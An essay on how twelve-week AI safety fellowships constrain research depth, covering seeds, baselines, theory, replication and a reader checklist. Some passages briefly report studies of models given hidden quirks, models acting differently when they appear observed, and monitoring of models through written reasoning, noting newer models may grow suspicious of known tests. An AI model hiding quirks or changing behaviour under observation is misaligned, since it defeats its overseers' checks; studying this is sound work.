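| | *A is for Absorption* | *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* | *Subliminal Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
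| Starting point for the count | 1 July 2024, start of the LASR round | Late February 2025, Betley and colleagues' preprint | March 2025, planned start of the cohort |
| First preprint | 22 September 2024 | 13 June 2025 | 20 July 2025 |
| Start to preprint | 12 weeks | Under 16 weeks | About 4 months |
| Preprint compared with the main phase | 2 days after it ended | 3 days before it began | About 2 months before it was due to end |
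| Main publication | NeurIPS, December 2025 | ICLR 2026, for the follow-up paper | 2026 |
| Preprint to main publication | Over 14 months | About 10 months, to the follow-up | Probably 5 to 14 months |
| Work inherited from others | Bloom's research and software; Gemma Scope | The discovery and its test questions | A misaligned teacher and tests for misalignment |
| Work added after the first preprint | Toy model, proof, more language models | An explanation of why the general solution wins | Mechanism, limits and defences, mostly by other researchers |

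## What short projects leave undone

A first preprint from a fellowship can contain a real discovery and still lack much of the evidence that other researchers need before they build on it. For example, the LASR team that found feature absorption added its toy model and two more language models only after the programme had ended. A paper's depth is hard to judge in general, but a reader can check for tests on several models and random seeds, strong baselines, rival explanations, theory, published negative results, code that others can maintain, and a line of work pursued for years. A twelve-week limit affects some of these far more than others.

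### What a reader can check

Short projects may not repeat their experiments across enough random seeds and models. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Suppose a new method scores three points higher than an old one, but scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of two points. With one run of each method, the difference is about one standard error from zero, so it could easily be luck. With five runs of each, it is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. Comparing three methods takes three runs on one model with one seed, but 45 runs on three models with five seeds each. Fellows can do these runs in parallel, so the limit is mostly compute. A paper with this gap reports results for only one model family, or gives error bars that measure variation across test questions but not across training runs.

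*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), by a LASR Labs team, found that relying on a single training setup can be misleading. The team gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 of these model organisms using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to find the quirks with four tools that examine a model's internals.

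Success in finding the quirks depended strongly on how the team had trained the model. The quirks were often harder to find when the team had mixed them into a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit would arise in practice. Most researchers add the quirk to a finished model instead, so a tool that works on their models may do worse on a real flaw. Even this paper has gaps, since the team tested different data orders for only one quirk and noticed after the experiments that one dataset contained many duplicates.

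Strong baselines take time because the fellow has to make the competing method work well. A day spent on this may shrink the fellow's own result, so it is easy to drop in week ten. The finished paper then compares the new method with nothing, or with an older method on its default settings. The same happens when fellows don't know the earlier work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods.

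Ruling out a rival explanation may take only a day or two, but often nobody thinks of the explanation until a sceptical outsider reads the draft, and many fellows have no full draft until the last week. *Replication of Koorndijk (2025)* gives an example, though not one known to come from a fellowship. A model that behaves differently when it appears to be under observation may be reasoning about the consequences or just reacting to particular words. The replication found that the results fitted the second explanation better. A paper that hasn't ruled out that explanation might describe what a model "hides" after testing only one wording of the prompt.

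A theory explains why an effect occurs and predicts when it should disappear. More compute rarely makes a theory faster to develop, so a short deadline limits theory more than most other parts of a paper. Without a theory, researchers can report which models a method worked on, but they have little basis for saying where else it should work.

Negative results often stay unpublished. Anthropic says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship, which leaves perhaps 70 who haven't. Some are still working, but others presumably had failed projects that outsiders can't learn from. A failed project also needs extra work before it is informative. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) uses a format that takes less work, in which a researcher on sabbatical wrote up only the abandoned projects that others could still learn from. Negative results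 are also missing from successful papers when researchers don't mention how many other methods they tried.

Code goes unmaintained because fellows move on and usually nobody pays them to keep working on it. Second Look Research's *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release would* reports that when a fellowship tried to repeat published experiments in summer 2026, some code was incomplete, some used different settings from the paper, and some authors had never released theirs.

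No single project can contain years of work on the same question. To find out whether that work followed, a reader has to check later whether the authors or anyone else returned to the claim.

Such gaps also arise outside fellowships. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie classified the papers alone, and a new paper can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. No study cited here compares fellowship papers with others on any of these points.

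### Quick feedback and career papers

Other critics worry more about which questions short programmes choose. In summer 2023, about a third of the final projects at MATS were evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth were in mechanistic interpretability. A reader of the programme's report saw this as a sign that MATS favoured projects with clear feedback and visible results over speculative or neglected ideas. The reader thought the right share for each might be half as large, or smaller.

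Ryan Kidd replied that he didn't see the mix as a distortion. MATS mainly supports research on systems like today's, and he thinks projects that frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value. He said MATS had also supported agent foundations and other neglected areas that summer, partly as a hedge. But he acknowledged that funders' preferences somewhat influenced which mentors MATS chose, and said he was looking for funders willing to back more speculative work.

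A MATS mentor thought most of the projects at a recent poster session were fairly shallow, even allowing for how hard deep work is in three months. The mentor thought fellows had an incentive to produce results they could show to others, because these help their careers most, even when their mentors want them to spend the time thinking. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly thinking about AI safety and writing a few blog posts, and believed this led to deeper thinking later. For a recent cohort, the mentor chose people who seemed happy to do the same.

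Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, criticised the programme more harshly in 2025. He said that the quality of the median fellow had fallen over several cohorts, and that half of them couldn't really explain by the end why AI might be an existential risk. He thought that companies hiring machine-learning researchers had pulled the programme towards their own needs, because they have the most money and attract the most applicants.

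Kidd disputed the claim about half the fellows, and said that mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. He added that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. He suspected that Habryka was really noticing a shift from theoretical mentors and research agendas to empirical ones. He thought it was good that fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy.

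Kidd's figures don't settle the argument because, as Habryka pointed out, the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were applying to advance their careers. The unsigned analysis of MATS selection found almost no change in average mentor ratings over four cohorts, and no link between coding scores and later ratings. Someone who attended in both 2023 and 2025 thought that most fellows in 2025 were very concerned about existential risk but that quality had probably slipped slightly, which partly supports each side.

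The shift towards empirical work is less disputed. Another reader's rough count found six mentors working on the basic principles of agency in an early, much smaller round, and two in a recent one. One defender argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so they mainly need people who can run experiments. A critic answered that the field lacks ideas likely to solve alignment. Both could be right, because a mentor may have dozens of useful experiments in mind without having a solution to the main problem.

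Kidd expects mentors to care more about strategic understanding as AI takes over some of the experimental work, and a recent paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program supports this view. In that paper, as MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises it, AI agents tried to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy in small models, and took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from human researchers.

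The comparison was unfair to the humans, who couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. The agents also had an automatic score for every failure they worked on. If agents do well wherever such a score exists, fellows may contribute more by working on questions without one, though those questions tend to be hard to answer in twelve weeks.

### Whether theory can fit

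The Alignment Research Center (ARC) partly offsets the time limit by having fellows join research already under way. According to MATS, the fellows work in ARC's offices and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about colleagues' work. Most take on several projects, so a fellow whose idea fails in week four can try another without learning a new field. Abram Demski's agent foundations stream also starts from his current research, whereas the four fellows at Dovetail had to learn the field first.

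PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) had more success with theory. It recruits researchers from other fields that study intelligent behaviour, usually with at least a PhD. Its three-month fellowship had 12 participants in summer 2024. One of them, Magdalena Wache, finished a full paper on factored space models, a mathematical framework for describing causes at different levels of abstraction.

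Another, Yevgeny Liokumovich, was an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. He worked on singular learning theory, which studies models in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Its central formula is roughly:

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

Free energy is a score for comparing models, and lower is better. It can be approximated from the number of training examples, the lowest average loss the model can reach, and a measure of the model's effective complexity. Liokumovich derived some of the smaller terms that this approximation leaves out. The theory already existed and the gap in it was well defined, so a mathematician could start work quickly.

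More open-ended projects made less visible progress. One fellow's conceptual study of what drives goal-directed thinking appeared as work in progress, and a part-time fellow's project on emergence remained preliminary. PIBBSS links the more complete results of 2024 to that year's more senior fellows. These are PIBBSS's own judgments, though six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher. PIBBSS also saw a need for more structured support after the fellowship. It had launched an affiliate programme in January 2024 to support longer research.

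Theory can therefore fit into three months if someone has already identified the problem and the fellow knows the mathematics. A newcomer who has to learn a field and find a new problem in it will probably need longer. Short programmes can still help start longer theoretical work. In the comments on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Kidd quotes Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research group whose work draws on singular learning theory. Hoogland thought something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

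Kidd seems to favour a division of labour. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he explains that MATS doesn't choose fellows for their original research ideas and mostly develops their scientific and engineering skills. He values PIBBSS partly because it takes riskier bets and develops people who can connect ideas from different fields.

### The case for a cheap early test

A twelve-week project that fails can save somebody years of work on a bad idea. Suppose one idea in ten is good and a full attempt takes two years. Trying 100 ideas would take 200 years of work and produce 10 successes, or one for every 20 years of work.

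Suppose each idea first gets a twelve-week trial, which wrongly rejects 30% of the good ideas and wrongly passes 20% of the bad ones. The trials take 23 years in total and leave 7 good ideas and 18 bad ones. Full attempts at those 25 take another 50 years, so each success takes about 10 years instead of 20.

The advantage disappears if good ideas often look bad at first. If the trial rejects 70% of the good ideas, only three remain, and each success takes nearly 22 years. These numbers are invented, but good theoretical ideas may often look bad at first, while many good experiments on existing models show promise early. For an idea that is slow to show promise, a mentor could ask after twelve weeks whether the fellow has found a reason it can't work, instead of asking for a result.

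Short projects also let more people try different approaches at once. MATS says it has tried since summer 2022 to do as much research in parallel as the available mentors and fellows allow. It thinks more careful, sequential work would make more sense if the field had longer before very powerful AI arrives. Marius Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

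This argument is strongest when the attempts differ. If forty fellows share a mistaken assumption, they may all fail. Transformer argues that the field's close social ties concentrate research in a few clusters.

Small experiments are also easier for other people to check. *Where are the AI safety replications* includes an account by someone who reproduced parts of the subliminal learning paper in three hours on the day it came out, then ran a workshop where MATS fellows attempted the same. A result that needs a year of work and a private model may be deeper, but outsiders will find it much harder to test.

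### What programmes can do about it

Extra time is the most obvious remedy, and the fellows in the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* clearly wanted it. It helps most with tasks that the fellow can already list, such as running more seeds, testing another model family or using a better baseline. Programmes can also lengthen the main phase for every fellow. OpenAI (2026) scheduled its pilot fellowship to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, which is almost 21 weeks. It is too early to judge the fellowship's results.

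Larger teams help with breadth. Four people share first authorship of *The Model Organism Lottery*, and one person would have struggled to train and match that many models in thirteen weeks. The team seems to have kept adding to the paper after its first version. In late August, MINT Research described it as covering 54 models. The current version has 61, plus 96 more that the team trained on the output of other models. A team can also assign one member to look for simpler explanations, which is difficult for someone working alone on a favourite idea.

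Working on the same agenda for longer can produce sharper questions. After the LASR programme, the same four people and their co-author Stefan Heimersheim studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Researchers normally train an oracle on a clean model, then use it to inspect modified versions. The team asked what would happen if the model used for training already had the flaw they were looking for.

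According to MINT Research, an oracle trained on a model with the Italian-food quirk detected that quirk with about 0.19 accuracy, compared with 0.65 for an oracle trained on a clean model. For the submarine quirk, the figures were about 0.03 and 0.7. Each oracle could still detect the other quirk. The team found a similar but weaker pattern in 20 models from another family, each hiding a secret word.

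The team already had the quirky models and knew how to train them, so they could start on the new question immediately. This is encouraging for programmes that want successive cohorts to work on one agenda, but it is a single case, and the same people did both projects. A new cohort would first have to learn the tools, and would need good notes or an introduction to the previous fellows. It might also repeat the mentor's mistakes, so an outside review of the agenda between cohorts would be sensible.

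Replication projects suit a short fellowship particularly well because the fellow knows the question on the first day and can compare the result with a published one. At Second Look Research, fellows found that the results of Google's experiments on monitoring models through their written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, a more capable model than those originally tested. Once the code works, repeating an experiment on a new model usually costs $5,000 or less.

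Second Look found that writing up a rerun could take longer than the engineering. It also acknowledges that reruns are unlikely to become full publications, so experienced researchers have little reason to do them. For autumn 2026, it planned a pilot with one part-time undergraduate. A reader warned that newer models may have seen the original paper during training and become suspicious of the test. Private versions of the test could avoid this, but they take time to build.

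*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a plan for a replication team with a summer fellowship, expects most replications to find at most a couple of minor problems. When a reader asked for a case in which an early replication would have saved other researchers significant effort, the author cited a Redwood Research paper on adversarial training (training a system on inputs designed to make it fail). However, Redwood had already admitted that parts of its original write-up were misleading. It is therefore unclear how much wasted work replication prevents. Its clearer benefit is showing which results hold up, especially when many later projects depend on them.

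None of these remedies is supported by evidence from a comparison group. For empirical programmes, the most promising combination is probably teams of two to four, time reserved for replication, and extensions for projects with specific gaps to fill. Theory programmes have more to gain from recruiting people who know the relevant mathematics and keeping them on the same problem for longer.

### A checklist for readers

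A fellow choosing next week's experiment can reasonably use a paper that does well on only two or three of these questions. A company deciding whether to rely on a safety method should want good answers to nearly all of them, including the one about outside checks. Several of the questions come from *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*.

- Does the main result appear in at least two model families and, if the authors trained models, across several seeds?
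- Is the difference too large to be luck, given how many things the authors tried?
- Did they compare their method with the simplest alternative, and put real effort into making that alternative work?
- What is the most boring explanation for the result, and which experiment rules it out?
- Do they say what failed and where the effect should disappear?
- Can a stranger run the code and get the main number, using the settings described in the paper?
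- Has anyone outside the author list repeated the result, preferably on a newer model?
- Does the abstract claim only what the experiments tested?
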